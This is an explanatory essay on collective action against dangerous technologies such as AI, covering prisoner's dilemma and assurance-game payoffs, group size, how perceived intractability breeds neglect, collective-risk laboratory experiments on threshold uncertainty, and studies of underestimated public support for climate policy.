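# Why coordination against dangerous technologies looks impossible, and when it is not

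## How a belief that coordination is impossible can make it so

In a collective action problem, each actor's own incentives or expectations lead to a result that is worse for all than one they could reach together. Overfishing and arms races are familiar examples, and dangerous technologies raise the same kind of problem. A new weapon, an industrial chemical or a powerful AI system may endanger everyone, yet each state or company expects to fall behind the others if it holds back. Joint restraint depends on what the parties stand to gain and on what they believe about one another. If enough of them believe that joint restraint will never happen, that belief can prevent it.

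David Hume's *Treatise* of 1739–40 describes two neighbours who own a wet meadow in common and would both gain from draining it. They can agree to do the work because each knows what the other thinks and sees that the project will fail if he himself drops out. A thousand neighbours could hardly manage it, because so large a plan is difficult to arrange and each looks for a pretext to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

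Once someone has drained the meadow, every owner benefits, including those who did not help. Economists call such a benefit a public good, meaning that nobody can easily keep non-payers from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment usually leaves no less for others. Street lighting, national defence and clean air are standard examples. Free riding means enjoying a benefit that others pay for without contributing. Garrett Cullity (2025) sets out the reasoning that leads to it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Free Rider Problem*. A member of the group will have the good without helping if the others produce it, and one member's help will not save it if they do not, so either way that member does better to contribute nothing. When everyone reasons like this, the group has a free rider problem even though nobody is free riding, because the good is never produced.

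Refraining from something can also be a contribution. The economist Vilfredo Pareto observed in 1916 that when everyone else refrains from a harmful act, the one person who goes ahead gains far more than he loses as a member of the community. Restraint over a dangerous technology creates the same incentive. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe it in AI safety, where a company benefits from its competitors' security work but would rather not pay for its own, and a country benefits when others restrict dangerous capabilities but would like to keep its own lead.

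Even when nobody contributes, contributing may have been in each person's interest. People can misjudge their own interest, and Cullity's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes among collective action problems cases where each person would do best by contributing but many wrongly think otherwise. People also dislike being the "sucker" on whom others free-ride, and may hold back for that reason even when they would benefit from contributing.

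### Two games for two states

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their development of a dangerous technology or race ahead, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other state faces the same payoffs.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in an assurance game | 1 |

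In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint cooperation. If the payoff for racing alone is 4, a state gains by racing whether the other restrains (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0), so both race and each gets 1. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. If the payoff for racing alone is 2, a state does better by restraining when the other restrains (3 against 2).

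Let *p* be the probability that one state assigns to the other's restraint. In both games, restraint yields 3 if the other state also restrains itself and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 3*p*. Racing in the assurance game yields 2 with probability *p* and 1 with probability 1 − *p*, for an expected payoff of 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above 1/2. This is the belief threshold, the lowest probability of the other side's cooperation at which cooperating is one's own best choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from racing is 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, which is always 1 more than the payoff from restraint, so racing is better however much one state trusts the other.

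Raising the payoff for racing alone turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If that payoff is *t* and the other payoffs stay fixed, the threshold is 1/(4 − *t*). It rises from 1/2 to 2/3 as *t* goes from 2 to 2.5, and reaches 1, or certainty, when *t* is 3. Above that, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The payoff for restraining alone matters as much. If it falls from 0 to −9 in the assurance game, the threshold rises to 10/11, about 91%, even though both states still like joint restraint best.

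In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) thought the fear of being cheated was the strongest force in the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. A hunter who will starve if he misses one meal may chase a rabbit instead of helping his companions hunt a stag, even though he prefers venison and trusts them. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does. But people may look at the same facts and disagree about whether a state could survive it. Opponents of a crash programme to build the American hydrogen bomb believed the country's margin of safety would survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

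Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The philosopher Brian Skyrms shows this in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004) for players who either always defect or cooperate until the other defects and then never cooperate again. If the prisoner's dilemma in the table is repeated, with a 60% chance after each round that another follows, two conditional cooperators expect a total of 7.5 each. A state that always races expects 5.5 against a conditional cooperator and 2.5 against another racer, while a conditional cooperator expects 1.5 against a racer. Conditional cooperation is now the best reply to itself, and a state does better by choosing it if it believes the chance that the other will do the same is above 1/3. Skyrms points out that the players still need trust. With these payoffs, the chance of another round also has to exceed one third,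 so a race that somebody can win for good remains a prisoner's dilemma. The conclusions of AI race models therefore depend heavily on the payoffs that modellers assume.

It also requires that each side can tell what the other has done. Verification is how parties to an agreement check whether the others are keeping it. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, lists the ability to distinguish cooperation from defection among the factors that affect whether states cooperate. In terms of the table, verification can affect two numbers. It gives a state better grounds for a high *p*, and by exposing cheating early, it shortens the time an honest party restrains alone, which makes the outcome scored 0 less harmful.

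If both states in the assurance game have a *p* of 0.3, each races, gets 1, and sees the other race, as it expected. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with an invented bank that was sound until a rumour of insolvency led its depositors to withdraw their money, which made it insolvent. In another of his examples, two nations are convinced that war between them is "inevitable", and each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones until the stockpiles help to bring the war about. Whoever predicted the outcome then cites it as proof. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, pessimism doesn't cause the race, because the states would have raced whatever they believed, and their low expectations of each other are correct.

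Whether coordination is possible depends heavily on which game the parties are in, and writers who find it hopeless tend to decide that at the start. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, argues that AI is structurally harder to govern than nuclear weapons were. One of the paper's five conditions for a "structural tragedy" is that defection pays more whatever the others do. Where that holds, the pessimistic conclusion mostly follows. Dasdan credits Jervis with showing that states have an incentive to arm regardless of what others choose, but Jervis opened with the stag hunt, in which every hunter's first choice is for all of them to cooperate. Jervis then argued that cooperation becomes likelier when the payoffs change in its favor, or when each side has more reason to expect the other to cooperate. Jervis added that states have a reason for caution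 that hunters do not, because leaders cannot bind their successors and even well-founded trust in today's government may not last.

A state can also make the opposite error. If it mistakes a prisoner's dilemma for an assurance game and restrains itself while the other does not, it gets a payoff of 0 when it could have had 1.

### The number of parties

Agreements seldom involve only two parties, and full compliance becomes less likely as the number of parties grows. If each necessary party complies with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, two will both comply 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), but ten will all comply only 35% of the time. Each of the ten would have to be about 98% reliable to match the 81%. The belief threshold also becomes harder to meet. Suppose a state benefits from restraint only if everyone else is restrained too, and it needs to be at least 50% sure of that. In a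 group of ten, it must then believe that each of the other nine is about 93% reliable.

Hume's thousand neighbours face this difficulty on top of free riding. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that free riding also increases with group size, and later laboratory experiments suggest the same. Still, the arithmetic can mislead in two ways. First, only the *necessary* parties count, and there may be far fewer of them than there are people affected. If three companies can build a technology, getting those three to sign an agreement matters more than getting two hundred signatures. Second, parties rarely decide independently. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) describes a model in which one central figure deals with everyone else and changes strategy less often than they do. If everyone is hunting hare and this figure switches to stag, everyone will probably be hunting stag two rounds later.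 The reverse happens just as easily, so a shared reference point makes outcomes more alike but not necessarily better. But where other states follow a few leading ones, the 35% figure for ten parties is too pessimistic.

Some large groups do succeed. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented communities that, under certain conditions, managed shared natural resources without state regulation or private ownership. Olson noted that unions attract members by adding private benefits such as cheaper insurance.

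### From pessimism to neglect

Perceived intractability is the belief that effort on a problem will achieve little or nothing, whether or not that is true. A problem is neglected when it gets less attention, money or effort than its stakes and real chance of progress would justify. Perceived intractability can cause neglect in at least four ways, and several can apply to the same person.

The simplest way this happens is that people don't try because effort seems wasted. An official or a charity with more problems than time drops the ones where work appears to achieve nothing. This is rational if the estimate is right. But people easily slip from thinking "very unlikely to succeed" to thinking "cannot succeed", and once they put the chance of success at zero, even very large stakes no longer affect their decision.

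The belief can also make itself true through expectations about others. Someone may think an agreement would work if everyone joined, but expect that others won't, and so not try. This is the assurance game with *p* below the threshold, and the expectation can form so early that nobody considers joint restraint at all. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson compared three cases: Britain builds and Russia does not, Russia builds and Britain does not, or both build and cancel each other out at considerable expense. He left out the case in which neither builds and both keep their money, and concluded in favour of building.

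Pessimism also stops people from developing the tools that would make agreement possible. Coordination is feasible when the necessary actors could adopt joint restraint and would have reason to keep to it, given what they can observe and enforce. That depends on earlier work, such as developing inspection methods, drafting texts, training staff and building relationships between people on each side. A government that considers agreement impossible has no reason to pay for this work. When the question next comes up, the tools are missing, and their absence looks inherent to the problem. Grey and Segerie are right that companies cannot credibly promise to keep safety standards without outside enforcement, but they are describing a world in which nobody has yet built that enforcement. Dasdan goes further, counting the impossibility of verification among the ways in which AI differs from the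 weapons that states have managed to control, and declining to propose solutions "whose feasibility our framework questions". This avoids wasted effort if the framework is correct, but if it is wrong, papers that follow Dasdan's example will help to prevent the tools from being developed.

Finally, people play down a problem when they dislike the solution. The psychologists Campbell and Kay named this effect in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In one of their experiments, participants read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the century and then evaluated a proposed remedy. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was a carbon tax or some other government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for instance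 through green technology. Democrats' beliefs did not change with the remedy. Participants with liberal views on gun control were likewise more likely to play down violent break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

These were small experiments, with 120 to 188 participants each, and the researchers themselves wanted larger samples. They also tested solutions that people found objectionable rather than unattainable. It is plausible that someone who sees no way to stop a danger will find reasons to think it less dangerous, to avoid living with a serious threat and no remedy, but Campbell and Kay's results support that only by analogy. People may often see international agreements as both objectionable and unattainable, because those who most dislike intrusive inspection or binding limits have a motive to call them unrealistic as well.

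### When giving up is reasonable

Putting little effort into a hard problem is sometimes the right decision. People can judge this by comparing the expected value of working on the problem, which is the chance of success multiplied by what success would be worth, with that of other uses of the same time or money.

People who compare charitable and research causes often split the good done by extra work on a problem into three factors: scale, tractability and neglectedness. Thomas Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) defines scale, which it calls importance, as the good done per percent of the problem solved. Tractability is the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percent increase in resources from one more dollar or hour, so here it measures only how little work a problem gets, whether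 or not that is too little. When the three are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done by the next dollar or hour.

Suppose two problems have equal stakes, but one has received 10,000 hours of work and the other only 100. An extra hour increases the total effort on the first by 0.01% and on the second by 1%. Even if the second is ten times harder, so that the same proportional increase solves only a tenth as much of it, the next hour spent there achieves ten times as much, because the problem has received a hundred times less work. The same would be true in expectation if the second problem had a 90% chance of being impossible but were otherwise as tractable as the first. An hour on either problem would have equal expected value only if that chance were 99%.

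All this assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort solves about the same share of the problem. Kwa uses the same assumption to argue that problems differ less in tractability than people suppose. If one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving a typical problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the resources, for the same chance. Kwa thinks most problems that are soluble in principle are at least that tractable. A problem ten times more tractable than the typical one would almost certainly be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rare. Most problems worth considering therefore fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. Someone who admits that a problem is 300 times larger than another, but sets it aside as 100 times less tractable, is making a much stronger claim than it sounds.

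A reader objected that this assumes its conclusion. Kwa replied that logarithmic returns are reasonable to expect when nobody knows how much effort a problem needs. If the amount could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort has a similar chance of being the one that solves the problem. The assumption is therefore a default for when people know little about a problem, and it no longer applies once they know something about the problem's structure.

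Some problems see no progress until effort reaches a minimum. Another commenter on Kwa's post gave the example of a COVID vaccine. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would not have appreciably improved the chance of supplying billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Coordination is often like this. In the assurance game above, work that raises each state's confidence in the other from 10% to 30% changes no decision, while work that raises it from 40% to 60% changes both decisions and increases each state's payoff from 1 to 3. A treaty with nine of its ten necessary members may be worth nothing. Early effort can still be worthwhile if it draws in later effort, but anyone who relies on that should be able to say where the later effort will come from.

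Other problems really are hopeless, at least for now. Kwa cites the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, despite the prizes for success, because nobody had a way to attack them. An agreement may be hopeless in the same way if no known method can detect cheating and cheating once wins everything. Even then, there is less reason to oppose research into detecting cheating than to oppose signing the agreement, because a state can fund the research without restraining itself or trusting other states.

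Low effort can itself be a warning that a problem is hard to solve. One commenter on Kwa's post observed that very neglected problems are often neglected for a reason, such as a legal barrier that keeps money from reaching them, and that there may be no organisation able to use the money. The commenter had looked into adaptation to extreme heat and found nobody to fund. But a lack of attempts is much weaker evidence that a problem can't be solved than the failure of capable people who tried hard, because each of the four routes to neglect would lead to few attempts whether or not the problem could be solved.

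## Laboratory games in which a group can lose everything

Economists can use small sums of money to run experiments that would be impossible with a real arms race, such as repeating it with more trust on each side. They give the members of a group some cash, set a target that the members must reach together, and take the cash away if the group misses it. By changing one rule at a time, they can see whether the group fails because its members distrust one another or because they earn more by holding back.

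Most of these experiments are based on one that Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, people played in groups of six. Each person received €40 and put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment. Most groups missed the target, and even when the risk of loss was 90%, only about half reached it.

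What these failures mean depends on the risk. An equal share of the target was €20, so each member who paid that share kept €20 if the group succeeded. Members of a group that paid nothing would keep an average of €4 each at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%, so people who refused to pay at 10% risk were right. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which puts language-model agents into a game of this kind, also identifies 50% risk as the point above which reaching the target is optimal.

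At 90% risk, the players needed little trust in one another. Suppose each chooses between paying €20 and paying nothing. Paying leaves €20 if the other five all pay and an expected €2 if they don't, while keeping the money leaves an expected €4 either way. Paying is better once the chance that all five others will pay exceeds one in nine, so each of them need only be about 64% likely to pay. Half the groups failed anyway, perhaps because players in the real game could pay as much as €40, which tempts the rest to pay slightly too little and leave a worried member to cover the gap. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most of the failed groups still faced the full 90% risk despite missing the target by only a small margin.

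### Known and unknown danger thresholds

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid the loss. In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players are uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not affect cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold for avoiding it made cooperation collapse. Their 2014 paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, added three intermediate levels of uncertainty to two treatments from the earlier study.

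The 500 students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each treatment. Each player received €11 and could use it to contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned every player €0.05. If the group's total fell below the danger threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group total and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. After some practice rounds with changing partners, they played once for real money.

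Without the €15 loss, this game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip costs €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to its buyer, although the ten players together receive €0.50.

A known threshold of 150 chips turns the game into an assurance game. If the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, the last player's 15 chips decide the outcome. They cost €6, return €0.75, and prevent a loss of €15, so the player ends up with €12.50 by contributing and €2.75 by giving nothing. If the others give nothing, the same chips can't prevent the loss. Between these two cases, contributing has the higher expected payoff if the player believes there is more than a 35% chance that the others will contribute, which is the net cost of €5.25 divided by the €15 loss.

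If the danger threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. With the usual €0.05 return, the chip is worth €0.20, but it costs €1 because the cheaper chips have run out. Buying it therefore loses €0.80, even for a player who is certain that everyone else will contribute. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they again face a prisoner's dilemma.

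Each chip is worth more when the range is narrower. With a range of 145 to 155, one chip lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer, so contributing pays again. The break-even width is about 15.8 chips, the €15 loss divided by a chip's net cost of €0.95. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed below that width and fail above it.

| Danger threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average pledge | Average contribution | Players who gave at least their pledge | Players who trusted the others' pledges "very much" |
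|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% | 47% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% | 47% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% | 27% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% | 29% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% | 10% |

The other six groups at 145–155 still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, but every group at 140–160 was certain to suffer it.

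Pledges hardly changed across the treatments, while contributions fell by half. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 66% of players said they had chosen their pledge mainly to get others to contribute, compared with 17% when the threshold was known. Barrett and Dannenberg asked about trust only after players had seen one another's contributions, so the answers partly reflect disappointment and are a poor measure of what players had expected. But players in all five treatments reported similar trust in people generally, and their average guess of the threshold was always close to 150. The groups that failed were therefore not more suspicious or worse at judging the odds than the others. Players in those treatments earned more by holding back, and those who doubted the pledges were right to do so.

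Real parties meet more than once, and they may learn where the danger lies as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment on the effect of such learning. In it, 240 people in groups of six played ten rounds with $40 each, and lost 90% of their remaining money if their group gave too little. In one treatment, groups knew the target was $120. In the other three, they knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Groups in two of those three received a surprise warning after five rounds, which narrowed the range to $84–156 in one treatment and $108–132 in the other. The average chance of avoiding the loss was 90% with a known target, 42% with an unknown one, 38% after the less precise warning and 61% after the more precise one. The more precise warning clearly raised contributions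 in the later rounds, but with only ten groups per treatment, the improvement from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant.

Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that uncertainty does less harm in a repeated game, based on a comparison with Barrett and Dannenberg's groups, which had almost no chance of success when the threshold could fall anywhere from 100 to 200. Much of that difference probably comes from the ranges of possible thresholds. A group that contributes $101, the average when the threshold is unknown, has a 42% chance that the threshold will be lower and the group will be safe. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups contributed 77 chips on average, which was less than the lowest possible threshold of 100.

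Players also declined to buy safety when it was cheap. After the sharper warning, $22 from each player would have made the group completely safe, but the groups aimed for about $20 each, or $120 in total, which left a 50% chance of disaster. Only two of the ten groups reached the $132 needed for safety. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, a 2025 experiment with a known target of 120 tokens, average contributions also ended just above the target and barely changed when players faced an additional risk. People seem to treat a stated target as the amount to give, whether or not it leaves a margin for error.

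### When the lowest contributor decides

In the games so far, a player might hold back out of distrust or in the hope of profiting from the others' generosity. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) describes an experiment in which only distrust remains, because nobody gains by doing less than the others. Each player picks an effort level from 1 to 7, and earnings depend on that number and on the lowest number anyone in the group picks. Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1, but a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 gets only $0.10.

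A player deciding between 7 and 1 should choose 7 only if they believe there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will too. In a group of 15, if people choose independently, each of the other 14 must be about 95% likely to choose 7.

The players could not talk, and after each round they learned only the lowest choice in their group. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber 2006) reports that in all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Of the 14 pairs who kept the same partner, 12 reached the best outcome. When Weber combined these results with those of later experiments, the lowest choice by the fifth round was 7 in 86% of the 37 pairs, 18% of the 27 groups of three, and none of the 24 groups of six or more.

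Going from two players to three lowered the success rate much more than the added chance of one more person failing would predict. If people in threes had been as reliable as people in pairs, about 80% of the threes would have succeeded. Doubt probably compounds, because each player lowers their choice when they expect the others to do the same. Three companies or states may therefore be considerably harder to coordinate than two, even if each is just as willing.

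Other rules mattered too. *When and Why?*, a survey by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), reports that pairs succeeded when the same two people met repeatedly but not when partners changed each round. Large groups quickly reached the best outcome when van Huyck and colleagues removed the penalty for choosing higher than the lowest player. When the penalty returned, the groups fell back to the lowest choices, despite their success without it.

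### Talk, leadership and early moves

Letting people announce their plans helps, though researchers disagree about how to describe the evidence. Blume and Ortmann had groups of nine play the lowest-contributor game, with each player announcing an intended number before every round. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2011), in *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, count the result as a disappointment because everyone chose 7 in all eight rounds in only one of eight sessions. Devetag and Ortmann, in a survey, present it as a success because announcements quickly led groups towards the best outcome, though Ortmann was also one of the experimenters. Eight perfect rounds is a severe standard, since groups of that size usually end at 1 when they can't communicate.

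Advice can work better when each player knows the others have heard it. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit gave players a written recommendation to choose the best option. In groups with stable membership, it worked only if somebody also read it aloud. In groups whose members changed each round, reading it aloud failed too, and the researchers had to add a bonus. They also describe an experiment by Brandts and Cooper in which a manager tried to raise the low effort of a firm's four workers. Bonuses helped, but messages from the manager helped more.

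Weber found a way to get some large groups to coordinate without talking. Each session began with two people and gradually added others, on a schedule that everyone knew, until 12 were playing. When newcomers had seen the earlier results, several groups kept their lowest choice above 1, and some kept it at 7. No group kept it above 1 if it started with 12 members or if its newcomers had not seen those results. An agreement that begins between two parties and admits others later may be more likely to succeed than one that needs everyone from the start, although Weber's newcomers had no reason to want the group to fail.

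Talk is less dependable when players can gain by free riding. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages about players' mood and expectations improved results by encouraging people who were already inclined to contribute, but committed free riders did not respond. Barrett and Dannenberg found the same limit with pledges. When the threshold was known to be 150, players whose group had pledged too little gave more than they had promised. Once the range of possible thresholds was wide enough to make holding back profitable, players broke their promises whatever the group's pledges added up to.

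Early sacrifice does not reliably get others to contribute either. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a game in which the software made three of the six players contribute the maximum for three rounds while the other three contributed nothing, which left the first three poorer. Once the players could choose freely, the richer ones continued to contribute much less. Letting everyone make pledges in rounds 4 and 7 greatly improved the chance of success, because the richer players promised to make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them. In another experiment, an interim target halfway through the game helped modestly. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* cites evolutionary simulations in which players who always give a fair share lose out to those who hold back at first and make up for it later.

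### From students to states and companies

The stakes in the laboratory are tiny, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave each player a separate €20 so that nobody could lose their own money. Larger stakes could make cooperation easier. In their model, the uncertainty a group can tolerate grows in proportion to the loss. With a loss of €150 instead of €15, a group could tolerate a range about 158 chips wide, and the 100–200 game would become an assurance game. A true catastrophe might therefore justify restraint even when nobody knows where the danger begins. But the players accepted the experimenter's figure for the loss, whereas governments and companies can disagree about how bad the outcome would be and whether it would reach them at all.

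A more serious difference is that nobody in these games profits from the dangerous activity. A player who holds back only saves what the chips would have cost, while a company that keeps building has a product to sell and a state may gain a military lead. In the game with a known threshold of 150, a player earns €9.75 more by contributing than by holding back if everyone else contributes. If holding back also brought a private profit of €10, and players kept that profit even after the disaster, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma even without uncertainty. Games in which players take from a shared pool are closer to the situation of companies and states. In those that Barrett and Dannenberg review, players claim as much as they like from a pool of unknown size and get nothing if the claims exceed it. When the size is very uncertain, players tend to overestimate it, claim more and expect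 others to claim more.

Most of the games also treat players as equals and show them exactly what everyone has contributed. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that when experimenters hand out unequal sums, the poorer players bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Unlike students in a laboratory, states can walk out over such a division. States also have to build and pay for ways to see what others do, whereas the laboratory software shows players this automatically.

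In other ways, coordination is harder in the laboratory than outside it. Devetag and Ortmann argue that coordination failure is probably the exception in real life, because real groups talk, watch one another and meet again, all of which improve results in experiments. This is a good argument about assurance games, but it barely applies to prisoner's dilemmas, for which Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement. In their 100–200 game, a penalty of slightly more than €0.80 for each chip withheld would make contributing worthwhile. The players would need to agree on the penalty in advance and be able to collect it from a member who refused to pay.

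## What people think others will do, and whether correcting them helps

Players in laboratory games can see what everyone else has paid, but voters facing a costly policy, and politicians deciding whether to propose one, mostly have to guess what other people would accept. A perception gap is the difference between the number of people who support something and other people's estimate of that number. People in an assurance game who guess too low may fall below the belief threshold and hold back needlessly. Much of the research on perception gaps concerns climate change. Researchers have measured the gap, then told people the true figure to see whether they act differently.

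### How far people underestimate one another

The economists Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. They asked whether people would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, and how many others in their country would do the same. According to Our World in Data's *More people care about climate change than you think* (2024), 69% said they would, but the average guess was that 43% of others would, and the average guess was too low in every country. The economists told Evans (2024), in *Why global support for climate action is ‘systematically underestimated’*, that they think people are "conditional cooperators", who contribute more when they believe others contribute, so pessimism about others itself reduces contributions.

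In Britain and the United States, only 48% of respondents said they would give, so pessimists there who guessed that fewer than half would give were right.

Americans make larger mistakes about specific policies. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 US adults to estimate the percentage of Americans who worried about climate change and who supported each of four climate policies. They compared the guesses with polls that the same survey company ran that year with the same policy descriptions. Support for the policies ranged from 66% to 80%, while the average guesses ranged from 37% to 43%. Democrats guessed higher than Republicans but still put every figure below half. People were no better at judging opinion in their own state than in the whole country.

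A more general question produced a smaller gap. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, asked 2,000 US adults in 2021 whether people in the country should try to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that 61% would say yes, but 79% did.

Some of the gap may come from the way people estimate proportions. When they are unsure, they guess towards the middle, which makes large shares look smaller and small shares look larger. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, by Kevin Tiede and colleagues, reports this pattern in five experiments with 5,081 people. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes one of these experiments, in which 37% of participants said they would give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4% did so when they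 had the chance. Participants slightly underestimated how many others would say they would give, and greatly overestimated how many would actually give.

| What people said or did | Actual share | Average guess | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would give 1% of income to fight global warming (125 countries) | 69% | 43% | Our World in Data |
| Support wind and solar power on public land (US) | 80% | 43% | Sparkman and colleagues |
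| Support a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies (US) | 67% | 37% | Sparkman and colleagues |
| Think people should try to fight global warming (US) | 79% | 61% | Andre and colleagues |
| Try to fight global warming themselves (US) | 62% | 51% | Andre and colleagues |
| Would give 1% of income to WWF | 37% | 34% | Milligan |
| Gave 1% of income to WWF | 4% | 23% | Milligan |

People who guess towards the middle could estimate 67% support as 55%, but they would not estimate it as 37% unless they already thought public support was low. Sparkman and colleagues found larger errors among people who lived in more conservative places or followed conservative news. The economists who ran the global survey suspect that people also see slow progress on climate change and wrongly conclude that others don't care. If so, one failure to coordinate makes the next attempt look less promising, even when the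 failure had causes other than indifference.

### Telling people the true figure

Pessimism about whether others will act may cause people not to act, or people who never meant to act may adopt it as an excuse. Experiments can separate these explanations by correcting randomly chosen people's estimates of what others will do. If the pessimism is only an excuse, correcting it should not change whether they act.

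Andre and colleagues tested whether correcting people's beliefs about others helps, in an experiment with 6,000 US adults. Each person divided $450 between themselves and a charity that offsets carbon emissions, and the researchers paid out the money for a random subset. Beforehand, one group learned that 62% of Americans try to fight global warming, another learned that 79% think Americans should try, and a third received no information. The first group donated $12 (4.7%) more than the third, and the second donated $16 (6.3%) more. The information also slightly increased support for climate policies, but it had no clear effect on people's willingness to protest, volunteer or contact officials.

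Those increases are at least as large as the correlation would predict. In the earlier survey of 2,000 people, a 10-percentage-point higher estimate of the share of Americans who favoured trying went with giving about $6.50 more. People in the experiment underestimated that share by 17 points on average. If the whole correlation were causal, fully correcting them would raise giving by about $11, but it actually rose by $16. So at least in this setting, pessimism about others reduced giving and wasn't just an excuse for giving less. But $16 is less than 4% of the money each person had to divide.

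Learning how many Americans try to act on climate change raised donations by $39 among people who did not believe that humans cause it, and had no significant effect on people who did. If discouragement had been holding people back, the effect should have been largest among those who already worried about climate change and thought they were alone. The sceptics may instead have moved towards what they now knew to be the majority view. This comparison was exploratory, and the difference was weaker for the other message.

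Later experiments found smaller effects. In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,801 Germans before the 2021 election and 2,019 of them again about two weeks later. Half saw a summary of real polls showing, for example, that 84% of Germans thought the government was doing too little to protect the climate. In the second survey, those who had seen the summary still gave higher estimates of public support than those who hadn't, but their own opinions and intentions had barely changed.

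The German study also asked people how likely parliament was to adopt each policy, which measures perceived intractability more closely than donations do. People who had seen the polls initially rated climate policies as slightly more feasible, but this effect had faded by the second survey, according to the University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little*. The election took place between the two surveys, so people answering the second one had fresher evidence about what parliament might do.

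Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, ran a similar test with 3,653 people in 11 countries. They told half of them what share of their fellow citizens believed that humans were at least partly causing climate change. People had underestimated that share by between 8 percentage points in Indonesia and 21 in Brazil. The information may have made those who held the belief themselves slightly more willing to voice it to strangers. It did not make them more willing to change how they lived, more likely to want the government to give climate change a high priority, or more confident that their country's citizens could prevent the harm together.

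They had probably absorbed the information, because the same message raised estimates of public agreement by 11 points in a follow-up with 219 Brazilians. But people can agree that a problem exists and still be unwilling to pay to solve it, so the message gave participants little reason to conclude that joint action would now work.

In Tiede's experiments, people who learned that 68% were willing to give 1% of their income said they were more willing to give, but did not give more. If as few people gave as in the earlier WWF experiment, a small effect would have been hard to detect. Tiede's participants were also deciding about their own income, while Andre's were dividing money the researchers had supplied.

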